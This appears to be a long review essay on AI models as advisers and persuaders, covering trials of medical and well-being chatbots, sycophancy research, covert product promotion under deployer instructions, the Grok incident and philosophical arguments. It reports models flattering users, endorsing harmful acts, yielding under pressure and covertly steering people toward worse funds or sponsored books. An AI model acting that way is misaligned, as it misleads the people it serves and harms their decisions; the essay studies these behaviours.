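Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, told Science News that "people struggle to get useful advice" from a system that has the medical knowledge (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). Doctors learn to deal with this by taking a history, asking questions that bring out what the patient hasn't thought to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's own account and a tidy medical case the "preformulation gap", and cites a 1975 study of 80 new patients at an outpatient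 clinic. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors reached after reading the referral letter and taking the history agreed with the one they finally accepted.

The experiment has two main weaknesses. One is that the participants were not ill, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or might be too frightened to. This was equally true of the control group, so it doesn't explain why people with a model did worse. The other is that the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and much better models have appeared since. A newer model might reduce the first loss by asking more questions, and the second by giving one clear recommendation. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models and human users, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

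Tests without human participants can't settle whether people are better off following machine advice. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more than the real participants did. The simulated patients' results on a given scenario didn't predict how well people had done on it. The models' scores on medical exam questions didn't predict this either. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a subject where fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right.

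### Six weeks with a well-being app

Developers design counselling chatbots to help people over weeks rather than answer one question. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested an app called Flourish on 486 students at three American colleges. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, discusses it with them and recommends an activity, such as journaling, going for a walk or complimenting somebody. One group got the app and instructions to use it at least twice a week, and the other went on a waiting list and kept their college's usual support.

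After six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but faster among those with the app, who also gained in resilience and sense of belonging. Mindfulness declined in the waiting-list group and held steady in the app group. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly, which may be because the researchers recruited ordinary students, not patients.

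These results are encouraging but not strong. Apart from the effect on positive feelings, most of the benefits only just reached statistical significance. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The use of a waiting list for comparison is a more basic problem. Students who know a new app is supposed to help may report feeling better whatever it contains, and the study can't separate this from the effect of Sunnie's advice.

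Luettgau and colleagues set a harder test than Cachia and colleagues because they gave their control group a friendly chatbot too. Advice might have looked better compared with no conversation at all, and Flourish might have looked worse if Cachia and colleagues had given half their students an app that chatted about films. The trials also differed in length, and six weeks of reminders may achieve what one conversation can't. Cachia and colleagues suspect that the app reduced loneliness partly because it prompted students to do things with other people. If so, those students followed a machine's advice and were better off for it, but the trial didn't test which part of the app was responsible.

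### Advisers that know the user

Joan's friend has known her for decades, and a chatbot can have a little of that knowledge if it is given information about its user. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, some people talked to a GPT-4o that had their age, other personal details and their answers to questions about the problem. Among them, 77.7% said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those who talked to a GPT-4o without this information. Their well-being at the follow-up was also slightly higher, but no higher than the hobby group's. The four-point gain is small, though a commercial chatbot with a memory of hundreds of conversations has far more information about its user than this one had.

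In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Topics included setting boundaries and repairing a friendship. One version of the model had no information from earlier conversations, another received summaries of them, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand.

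Personalisation mattered less than repeated use. Over the five days, people came to find all three versions more competent and useful, felt closer to them, and became more willing to take their advice. On the first day, people were less inclined to accept advice from the two personalised versions, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. They may have disliked an unfamiliar system that seemed to know them. But the version with a memory had nothing stored on the first day, so at least part of the reaction must have come from its instructions to personalise.

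The researchers also asked people, before and after the five days, how comfortable they would be asking different advisers for help. Afterwards, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend or an expert, by more than 0.6 standard deviations, and the gap was larger for an acquaintance. Comfort with asking other people had fallen among those who used the version without personal information or the version with a memory, but not among those whose model had the questionnaire profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model which draws on survey answers feels more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend, while one that remembers yesterday's conversation feels more like a person.

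That explanation is a guess, and it doesn't account for the fall among people whose model had no memory. Everyone in the study also talked to an AI, so there is no comparison group for the effect of thinking about difficult relationships for five days alone. Someone who has spent five days going over a quarrel with her sister might feel less like raising it with anyone. People also reported only how comfortable they would feel, so to find out whether machine advice replaces human advice, researchers would have to follow people for months and count how often they still called a friend.

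## Does a machine adviser serve the person who asks?

Clear, well-written advice can still fail the person who asked for it, because the adviser may tell them what they want to hear or may be working for somebody else. Language models side with their users more often than human strangers do, and they promote a bad product well when a deployer instructs them to. Human advisers also flatter people and take commissions, so it matters whether machines are worse, and whether disclosure, a legal duty of loyalty or different training would help.

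### Siding with the user

The first fault is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or approve of its user more than the case warrants. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They gave the models requests for personal advice, statements about harmful or dishonest acts such as faking a former supervisor's signature, and posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Another model checked whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

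| Material | Number of texts | Humans endorsed | Models endorsed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Posts whose writers the forum judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The paper's main finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% is a difference in percentage points, so it understates the relative difference. On requests for advice, the models' rate was more than twice the human rate. But the percentages exclude replies that took no clear side, and the typical model took a clear side on only about 885 of the 3,027 requests.

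The approval often didn't sound like flattery. One user asked whether it had been wrong to deceive a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. A model replied that this behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Users couldn't tell when a model was being too agreeable, according to Cheng's university (Stanford, 2026).

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Those who got approval rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and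 about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

People rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to come back for advice. Suppose Joan has shouted at her brother about the care home and asks a chatbot whether she went too far. If it answers that anyone under that much strain would have snapped, she will feel better and be less likely to ring him. She may also not consider his side, because the approving replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often.

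The experiments compared approval only with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from people losing confidence after a model criticised them rather than gaining it after praise. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the real quarrels, and some of the people who got disapproval may have done nothing wrong. The experiments therefore show that a model's verdict influences people. The evidence that the verdict is too often favourable comes from the comparison with humans, which critics have questioned.

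### Are people more honest?

Strangers on a forum for passing judgement may be harsher than anyone Joan knows. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to *Science* that highly rated online comments may not reflect real social life, where people flatter one another too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Joan's oldest friend, for example, might well tell her that her brother deserved it.

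Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on what people take the machine to be. They chose outsiders with no stake in the quarrel because many users think of AI as a neutral outsider. They found the same pattern when they used paid online workers as the standard instead of the forum. They agreed that nobody knows whether close friends would be more or less honest.

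The lottery experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* is better evidence, because its human advisers did the same job as the model. The model went along with people in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. The human advisers were also strangers, so the result doesn't show how a friend would compare.

In that experiment, more agreement didn't make people more confident in their decisions. Their average confidence was practically the same after talking to the model (82.7) as after talking to a human (83.4). *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that although its model's language was measurably sycophantic, people who consulted it made choices that were more alike and, where there was a right answer, more accurate. A more sycophantic version of the model made people's choices converge less.

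These results and Cheng's can both be right. A flattering model still supplies facts and reasons, which help someone with a question about the world. Joan's question about her brother is partly about whether she behaved badly, so she wants a particular answer, and the model has heard only her account. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy could have stronger effects on decisions tied to a person's identity.

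### How training on approval produces flattery

A slight preference for agreement can grow when developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Imagine that raters see two equally good replies to Joan, one siding with her and one suggesting an apology, and that they choose the first 55% of the time. In the standard mathematical description of this training, the second model, which imitates the raters, learns to score the agreeable reply higher by

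ln(55 / 45) ≈ 0.20

Training then multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.20/β), where β is a setting that controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the factor is e², or about 7.4. A model that used to give each reply half the time would now side with Joan 88% of the time (7.4 / 8.4), even though raters preferred the agreeable reply only 55% of the time. The figures are invented, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same process, in which biased comparisons produce a biased score, which in turn produces a more agreeable model.

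OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it made the model too flattering. The company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to thevergetoday's *Openai chatgpt gpt 4o update sycophantic*.

It is less clear how much human raters are to blame. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large collections of human comparisons between replies. Raters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one in all three, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and many of the clearest preferences for agreement were in cases where the user was right. But on mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the difference reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two replies. In a collection with raters from five countries,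 it was slightly negative (−2.3). Whether training rewards flattery thus seems to depend a good deal on whom developers ask and how.

The Meta study also found two sources of inappropriate agreement that don't involve human raters. The first is grading by another model, which developers increasingly use. When the grading instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy, a small Llama model ended up agreeing inappropriately about 3 points more often than when the instructions downplayed them. The second is information about the user. Across 14 models, placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. A chatbot that remembers Joan may therefore give her more relevant advice but also be more likely to take her side.

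### How the newest models score

Current models still give in to users who press them. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations with a simulated user who doesn't accept the first answer. In the running example, a team lead wants help with a complaint accusing a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose, and has no evidence of intent. The model should hold its position if the team lead just insists that it take their side, but change it if they produce a message in which the colleague admits to doing it on purpose.

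Grok 4.6 failed the sycophancy test in 26.2% of conversations, GPT-6 Astra in 27.4%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. These rates are useful for comparing models but probably exaggerate how often the models flatter people in daily use, because the researchers favored harder scenarios. They wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a separate test model fail, kept that one.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used a test that largely avoids the objection about Reddit. They described each quarrel twice, once from each side, and asked the model each time whether the narrator was in the wrong. A model that clears both narrators is probably siding with whoever is talking, although in some quarrels nobody is at fault. DeepSeek's model cleared both in 82.3% of cases through the interface for software developers, but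 in 43% through the consumer app.

The other three models were more sycophantic in their consumer apps than through the developer interface. Across Klem and Peters's four measures, ChatGPT scored 81.6% in the app and 63.6% through the developer interface, Claude 63.8% and 45.4%, and Gemini 57.4% and 47.1%. Some of what they counted as sycophancy, such as softening a criticism, may be ordinary tact. But nearly all research on sycophancy uses the developer interface, so it may underestimate how much the public encounters.

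Anthropic reports much lower figures from real conversations. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic was grading its own product with its own model, which is a reason for caution. The tests also measured different things. Klem and Peters drew most of their scores from quarrels in which readers had already found the user at fault, while most people who ask Claude for guidance aren't trying to excuse bad behaviour.

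### Choosing between two index funds

An adviser who works for someone else is easier to study, because researchers can set up a choice in which one option is worse for everybody. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, did so with 3,700 people, 2,300 of whom played investors. Each investor had 100 units of play money in each of six periods, worth a little real money at the end, and decided how many units to put into an index fund every time. They then chose between two funds that followed the same index:

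| | Commission on each purchase | Fee on the final value |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 2 units | 9% |
| Fund B | 6 units | 3% |

For someone who invests x units each time, the final value is

(x − commission) × (1 − fee) × growth of the index

Growth is the same for both funds, so it can't affect which is better. Before growth, investing 50 units gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 in Fund A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 in Fund B. Investing 100 units gives 89.2 in Fund A and 91.2 in Fund B. Fund A is better for anyone who invests 66 units or less, and Fund B is better for anyone who invests more. Although the arithmetic is simple, more than a third of the people without an adviser got it wrong.

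The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which could do the sum. When the researchers asked it neutrally which fund was better, it was right in 99% of 1,000 trials. In the experiment, they instructed it at random to promote either the better fund or the worse one. The human advisers earned a commission if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. The table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund:

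| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The same model could thus help people avoid a mistake or persuade them to make one, depending on a line in its instructions. Competence gave people little protection. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly on their own, but fewer than half did after talking to a chatbot that promoted the worse fund. People were still fairly satisfied with the neutral-looking chatbot when it promoted the worse fund, rating it 3.75 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

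Human professionals did nearly as much damage. They worked with only 200 investors, and their result for the worse fund doesn't differ significantly from the chatbot's. Greubel and colleagues also cite evidence from real markets, such as Indian insurance agents recommending strictly inferior products that paid them commission. Some human advisers sincerely believe in their costly advice and buy the same expensive funds for themselves.

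GPT-5 mini gains nothing from either fund, so the conflict of interest that Hobbes warned about lies with whoever writes its instructions. This makes disloyal advice easier to organise. A bank that wants its staff to sell a poor fund has to pay or pressure each of them, and some will refuse or warn their clients. If the bank uses a chatbot, it can change the advice to every customer at once by rewriting the instructions.

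### Grok and South Africa

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers questions on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company reversed the change, published the instructions and promised closer monitoring.

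If xAI's explanation is right, one person with access changed what Grok told users across a whole network, and this wasn't company policy. Users couldn't see the instruction, and noticed the change because the remarks were so out of place. If Grok had made the same claims only to people who asked about South Africa, the claims would have looked like ordinary answers. The episode is evidence of how easily a deployer's model can steer what people hear, but not of whether anyone believed the claims.

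### Disclosure

Disclosing the conflict of interest made no detectable difference to investors' choices, although Greubel and colleagues had expected it to make them more sceptical. The researchers told some users of the bank's chatbot that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of these users chose the better one, compared with 34.4% of users who weren't told about the bonus. However, the researchers didn't disclose which fund earned the bonus, so people couldn't tell in which direction to correct.

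Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a more specific warning. They had 2,012 regular readers of e-books pick one to keep from an online catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored":

| How people chose | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
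| Chatbot promoting sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot promoting them while hiding that it did so | 40.7% |

The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. A sponsored book may suit a reader as well as any other, so these people had less reason to resist than the investors did. Still, most people chose a sponsored book even though the labels named the exact products.

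Telling people only that they are dealing with a machine seems no better. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who believed a human had written it, but it swayed them just as much. Yet the European Union's AI Act, as Greubel and colleagues point out, generally requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but not whose interests the AI serves.

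Joan can learn from a disclosure that she should be suspicious, but not what is wrong with the argument. To protect herself, she would have to work out the fees on her own, which is what she wanted help with. Disclosure might help more where people can easily turn to another adviser, an option neither experiment offered. It also gives journalists and regulators something to check.

### A duty of loyalty

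A legal duty of loyalty puts the burden on the adviser instead of the client. Financial law already imposes such duties. Under MiFID II, the European Union's rules on investment services, a firm that gives investment advice must act in the client's best interests, and using software doesn't reduce its responsibility. The firm also may not reward staff for recommending one product when another would suit the client better. In the United States, investment advisers owe their clients fiduciary duties, meaning they must put the client's interests first. Brokers fall under a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, which they can't satisfy by disclosure alone. The American regulator has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products would violate the rule.

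On paper, these rules forbid much of what the chatbot did, but they have gaps. Greubel and colleagues note that MiFID II covers a chatbot that recommends a particular fund to a particular investor, but may not cover one that recommends only a provider. They want regulators to say clearly that programming a model to favour a product is like paying staff to favour it. They also propose barring firms from recommending a product that is worse in every circumstance than an available alternative, unless the firm records a reason specific to the client.

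How well a duty of loyalty would work for machines is uncertain, because neither experiment tested one and commissioned agents have sold bad products under existing rules. But a machine's loyalty should be easier to check than a person's, because a human adviser would notice being questioned a thousand times. Adapting the researchers' test of GPT-5 mini, an inspector could give a thousand cases to both the bank's chatbot and the same model with neutral instructions, then compare the recommendations.

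Flattery is harder to regulate. A company could run a sycophantic chatbot without selling Joan anything, and she would probably be satisfied with it. But the company would still have an interest in flattering her, because people return to a model that takes their side. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators treat sycophancy as a harm in its own right and require companies to test for it before release. An inspector would then have to decide how much agreement is too much, which is far less clear-cut than comparing fees.

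### Changes in training

Developers can train models to flatter less. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back, and in 9% of the others. It therefore wrote artificial relationship conversations in which users pushed back in similar ways, and trained newer models on them, with another copy of Claude grading the replies. On difficult relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects. The company says it can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the new training, since much else changes between models.

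A model pushed too hard against sycophancy can become discouraging or cold. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed models to put accuracy first, the models gave in less often but became colder, and sometimes ignored what users had said about their feelings. If an adviser coldly tells Joan that she owes her brother an apology, she may stop listening even if the advice is right.

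Training against flattery also does not stop a deployer from turning the model against its users. In the book experiment, the five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not differ significantly in how well they promoted the sponsored books. One of them was GPT-5.2, so whatever had mostly kept that model from arguing for conspiracy theories did not stop it from selling covertly. Developers also have a commercial reason to allow this, because the companies that instruct models to sell covertly are their customers. If one developer made its models refuse, a bank could switch to another developer's, unless the law also held the bank responsible for the advice.

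## What would be gained and lost if machines did most of it?

If developers solved the problems of flattery and divided loyalty, so that every model gave sound advice and worked only for the person asking, would anything be left to worry about? *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026) reports that the philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku have asked this about a technically perfect AI. If nothing would be left, people should let such machines do most of the advising and persuading, since many people now get poor advice or none. Any remaining worry would mean that the human practice is worth keeping even where a machine does the task better.

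### Advice for people who have none

The case for machine counsel is strongest for people who, unlike Joan, don't know a nurse, because without it they often have to guess. Rich people have always been able to call a good lawyer, doctor or accountant, and a machine could give nearly everyone something similar at very little cost.

Money isn't the only obstacle. A man who is ashamed of his debts may not want to tell his bank or his sister. A chatbot is available at three in the morning and doesn't get impatient when he asks the same question for the fifth time. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* argues that people who fear burdening their friends are often too pessimistic, because research consistently finds that people underestimate how much they enjoy heartfelt conversations. That finding gives Joan a good reason to ring her friend, but it helps the man with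 debts less, since he may be right that his sister would tell the whole family.

Machine advice could also help people question the experts they do have. In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) predicts that AI will reduce experts' "intellectual market power". Page's example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19. Raoult answered doubts in a television debate by saying, "I'm not you; I'm a doctor and a scientist." Most viewers couldn't answer that, but someone with a capable model could ask what trials of the drug had found.

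The same argument applies to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, capable AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals. A village hospice that can't afford professional canvassers could use a model like the one that raised more than such canvassers did for Save the Children. A tenants' group could have an advocate as able as the property company's.

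This case supports giving a model to people who have no adviser, but it doesn't show that Joan should stop asking the nurse. A council that can offer every family a chatbot might also stop paying for nurses' visits. Families who relied on the nurse would then lose her because of a service meant for people without an adviser.

### What ELIZA taught Weizenbaum

People also argued that the first chatbot could give more people access to counsel. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known version, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed and turning their statements into questions. It understood nothing, but people confided in it, and some of Weizenbaum's colleagues asked to be alone with it. Psychiatrists suggested using such programs with real patients because there were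 too few therapists.

Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not give some tasks to computers even if computers can do them. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes the book at length. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some human functions, such as therapy, involve respect, understanding and love between people.
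2. A computer can produce the words that go with these attitudes, but it can't have the attitudes.
3. So people should not substitute computers for humans in these functions, however well the computers perform.

"Respect, understanding, and love are not technical problems," he wrote, so a better program would not have changed his mind.

Even if the argument is sound, it covers only part of counsel. Weizenbaum was happy to let an automatic pilot keep an aeroplane on course. Joan mainly needs a correct answer when she asks whether the value of her father's house affects his care fees, but she may need someone who cares about her when she asks whether she is allowed to stop driving over every night. Scientific American notes that people who ask for moral advice often want intimacy more than instruction, and that confiding in someone is a quick way to feel close to them. If Joan confides in a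 machine instead of a friend, they both miss out on that closeness.

The conclusion also depends on assuming that the missing attitudes matter more than the help. Weizenbaum asked whether it really helps people to prefer a machine's therapy to another person's, but someone who has spent eight months on a waiting list doesn't have that choice. His argument is stronger against a health service that could hire therapists but buys software instead.

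No experiment could settle how much the attitudes matter, but Weizenbaum also made a testable prediction. He feared that computers would lead people to see themselves and one another as machines, and that a therapist who worked this way would become "an information processor following rules". The nearest evidence concerns contact between people. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed 439 users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year, and found that those who used it more intensively spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The associations were small, and people who are already isolated may use such services more.

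### Being told and being shown

Joan might also lose something by following good advice that she doesn't understand. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) illustrates this with two colleagues, Sonja and Rahij. If Rahij says that it is raining and Sonja takes his word for it, she has deferred to him. If he points out of the window and she sees the rain, he has, in the paper's terms, inspired her, and what she has learned doesn't depend on whether he is reliable.

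Moral deference works the same way as taking Rahij's word, and Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue that it doesn't make anyone a better person. Someone who does the right thing only because a model recommended it has the same motives as before, and won't know what to do when the model is unavailable. They therefore want machine advisers to be Socratic, asking questions and leaving the conclusion to the user. Such an adviser might ask Joan what her father does in his garden, or which mistake she would regret more.

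Inspiration also works when the speaker is unreliable. In another of their examples, Rahij jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her new paper, which he hasn't read. She thinks back over her draft and finds a real mistake. A model could help Joan in the same way even if it has no beliefs and can't give its word.

The paper treats motives as more important than consequences, at least where the aim is to make people morally better. But Joan isn't asking for advice to improve her character, and her father would presumably put the consequences first. He is better off if she follows a recommendation she doesn't fully understand and hires a night carer this week than if she reaches the same conclusion by herself after his third fall.

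Telling whether someone has been inspired is also harder than it sounds. In Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 50 specialists in working out cause and effect from data analysed a policy with an AI agent's help, then recommended whether to extend or end it. The analysis involved four choices of method. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the specialists didn't know it had been assigned a side.

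Participants chose the agent's option on 86% of the questions of method, where chance would give 50%. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all.

These specialists could all give reasons, so they hadn't simply obeyed a verdict. Yet if the coin had landed the other way, most of them would probably have given the opposite reasons with equal conviction. Because both options were defensible, going along with the agent was not a mistake, and the specialists might have resisted a bad suggestion. But much of counsel also involves choosing between two reasonable options. Having the model ask questions instead of giving advice wouldn't remove the problem, because a model that asked Joan only about her father's falls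 would lead her to the care home without recommending it.

### Losing the habit of judgement

The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry about what happens when people stop deliberating altogether. Yang sets out their argument, which comes from Aristotle's account of happiness. In a shortened form:

1. Living well consists partly in using reason well, which includes practical wisdom.
2. People develop and keep practical wisdom by using it.
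3. Machines that decide whom to hire or who gets a loan take away occasions for using it.
4. So people who rely on such machines live less well, even if the decisions become fairer.

The first premise is a view about what a good life is, and no measurement could refute it. People who think a good life is a pleasant one will reject it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls the loss of such abilities moral deskilling, gives it some support by comparing moral skill with map-reading. Map-reading is useful only for getting somewhere, so nobody loses much if a phone does it for them. Vallor thinks moral skills are valuable in themselves, and that people who couldn't act justly or compassionately without a machine would be "diminished as creatures". On this view, cooking or driving better would not make up for the loss.

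Researchers can test the second and third premises, and the evidence from other skills is mixed. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite research in which constantly using satellite navigation made people worse at orienting themselves, but also a study of professional Go players who improved after observing how AI programs play. The difference may be that a driver only has to follow the next instruction, while a Go player has a reason to work out why the machine's move was better. If so, Joan's judgement might improve if she argued with a model about her father, and decline if she only asked it for verdicts. None of this research measured moral judgement.

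Yang accepts much of this argument but doubts that people would hand over enough decisions to harm themselves. He argues that a machine can't bear responsibility, so people can't hand moral judgement over to it and have to stay involved. This seems too hopeful, because even if people shouldn't shift such decisions to a machine, they still might. Drivers remain responsible for where they go, and many still follow the navigation system down the wrong road. The specialists in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment had to put their names to a recommendation, and a coin toss still determined most of their analysis.

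A stronger reply is that Eisikovits and Feldman discuss machines that decide, whereas Joan would only be taking advice. People have always asked friends what to do without losing the ability to judge. But they haven't asked friends about everything, as they could with a chatbot.

Professional advisers may have more to lose than their clients. Joan will choose a care home once or twice in her life, so she will never become good at it. The nurse became good at it by advising hundreds of families. If families consult a machine instead, younger nurses won't get that practice, and eventually there may be nobody who can tell when the machine is wrong.

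*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) describes theories on which this kind of loss becomes permanent because, past a certain point, people would no longer have the skills, institutions and political standing they need to take decisions back. But there is no widely accepted way to measure how far the loss has gone. A direct test would be to give some people a good model for a year, then take it away and compare their judgement with that of people who never had it. Most trials of machine advice have lasted days or weeks, too short to show whether anyone's judgement declines.

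### Who answers for bad advice

If the nurse gives reckless advice, she has to answer for it. Yang argues that a machine never could, using Aristotle's two conditions for responsibility: acting voluntarily and knowing what one is doing. A sufficiently advanced machine might meet the first, because it could weigh alternatives, object to an instruction and propose something else. Yang thinks it would fail the second, because knowing what one is doing includes seeing what matters morally, and people do this partly through feelings such as fear, pity and shame, which a machine lacks.

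Even if Yang is right, someone could still answer for the advice. When a faulty lift injures someone, its owner or manufacturer has to pay, though the lift itself isn't responsible. A law could treat a chatbot's deployer the same way. The danger is that everyone involved will have someone else to blame. The deployer can blame the developer, the developer can say that Joan left out an important fact, and Joan can say that she trusted the machine. Researchers could check, country by country, whether laws, contracts and court decisions allow people who get bad advice to win compensation.

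Liability would give companies a reason to be careful, but it wouldn't give Joan an adviser who regrets what happened. How much this matters depends on what human advisers offer. Yahnite (2026), in *AI cannot take responsibility for bad leadership*, writes that AI can produce a sales strategy but "cannot take responsibility for whether that strategy destroys your business". Yahnite sells advice to small companies and so competes with chatbots. One client arrived with a chatbot's recommendation for a sales tool, and Yahnite recommended one that better suited the company's budget. If Yahnite's choice had turned out badly, the client could have ended the contract, but any employees who lost their jobs would have been no better off than if a machine had chosen. Responsibility of this kind gives advisers a reason to be careful, but it does little for the people harmed when the advice is bad.

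In persuasion, the corresponding worry is that nobody vouches for the words. In *Democracy, AI and Cognitive Surrender*, Ignatieff (2026) describes giving Microsoft's Copilot a name, a lecture title, a city and a time limit. Ninety seconds later it had written a plausible lecture, with one sentence he thought rather good. He threw the text away because delivering it would have meant "lying to my Barcelona audience".

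That seems right about a lecture, which people attend to hear what the speaker thinks. But politicians have long used speechwriters, and most listeners don't feel cheated as long as the politicians mean what they say. If a volunteer at a small charity reads a model's appeal, checks the facts and agrees with every word, she can honestly sign it. She can't vouch in this way for a chatbot that holds ten thousand conversations overnight, because nobody reads its messages before the donors do.

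### Who owns the best persuaders

Persuasive machines could shift influence as well as responsibility. In the contests between AI and humans, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for groups of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways this ability could make powerful actors more powerful. Rich campaigns, companies and governments might get the best systems and use them against rivals who can't get them. Or everyone might have equal access, and the companies that supply the models would gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

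Access to a good model may turn out to be the smaller problem, since even a group without much money can probably build a persuasive one. But if everyone has the same model, they still won't all have the same audience. Suppose a large charity reaches 100,000 possible donors and a small one reaches 1,000. The large charity employs canvassers who raise 6.6 pence per conversation, as in the experiment with Save the Children. The small one relies on volunteers who raise, say, 3 pence. Then both switch to an AI that raises 21.3 pence:

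| | Large charity | Small charity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With human persuaders | £6,600 | £30 | £6,570 |
| With the same AI | £21,300 | £213 | £21,087 |

The small charity's income rises sevenfold and the large charity's about threefold, so the argument from access is right that the small one gains relative to its rival. But the gap in pounds also triples, because the large charity reaches a hundred times as many people. In reality both charities would raise less, because donors would run out of money or patience. The example still shows why equally good persuaders don't give charities equal influence, especially since few people answer campaign messages.

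It is harder for competition to reduce the power of the companies that supply the models. xAI had to explain how one unauthorised change made Grok bring up South African politics with users across a whole social network. OpenAI released a model that mostly wouldn't argue for conspiracy theories. Most people would welcome that, but a company could use the same kind of control to deny help to one side of a referendum. An outside inspector could look for this by asking each company's model to argue both sides of a thousand political questions and comparing the results.

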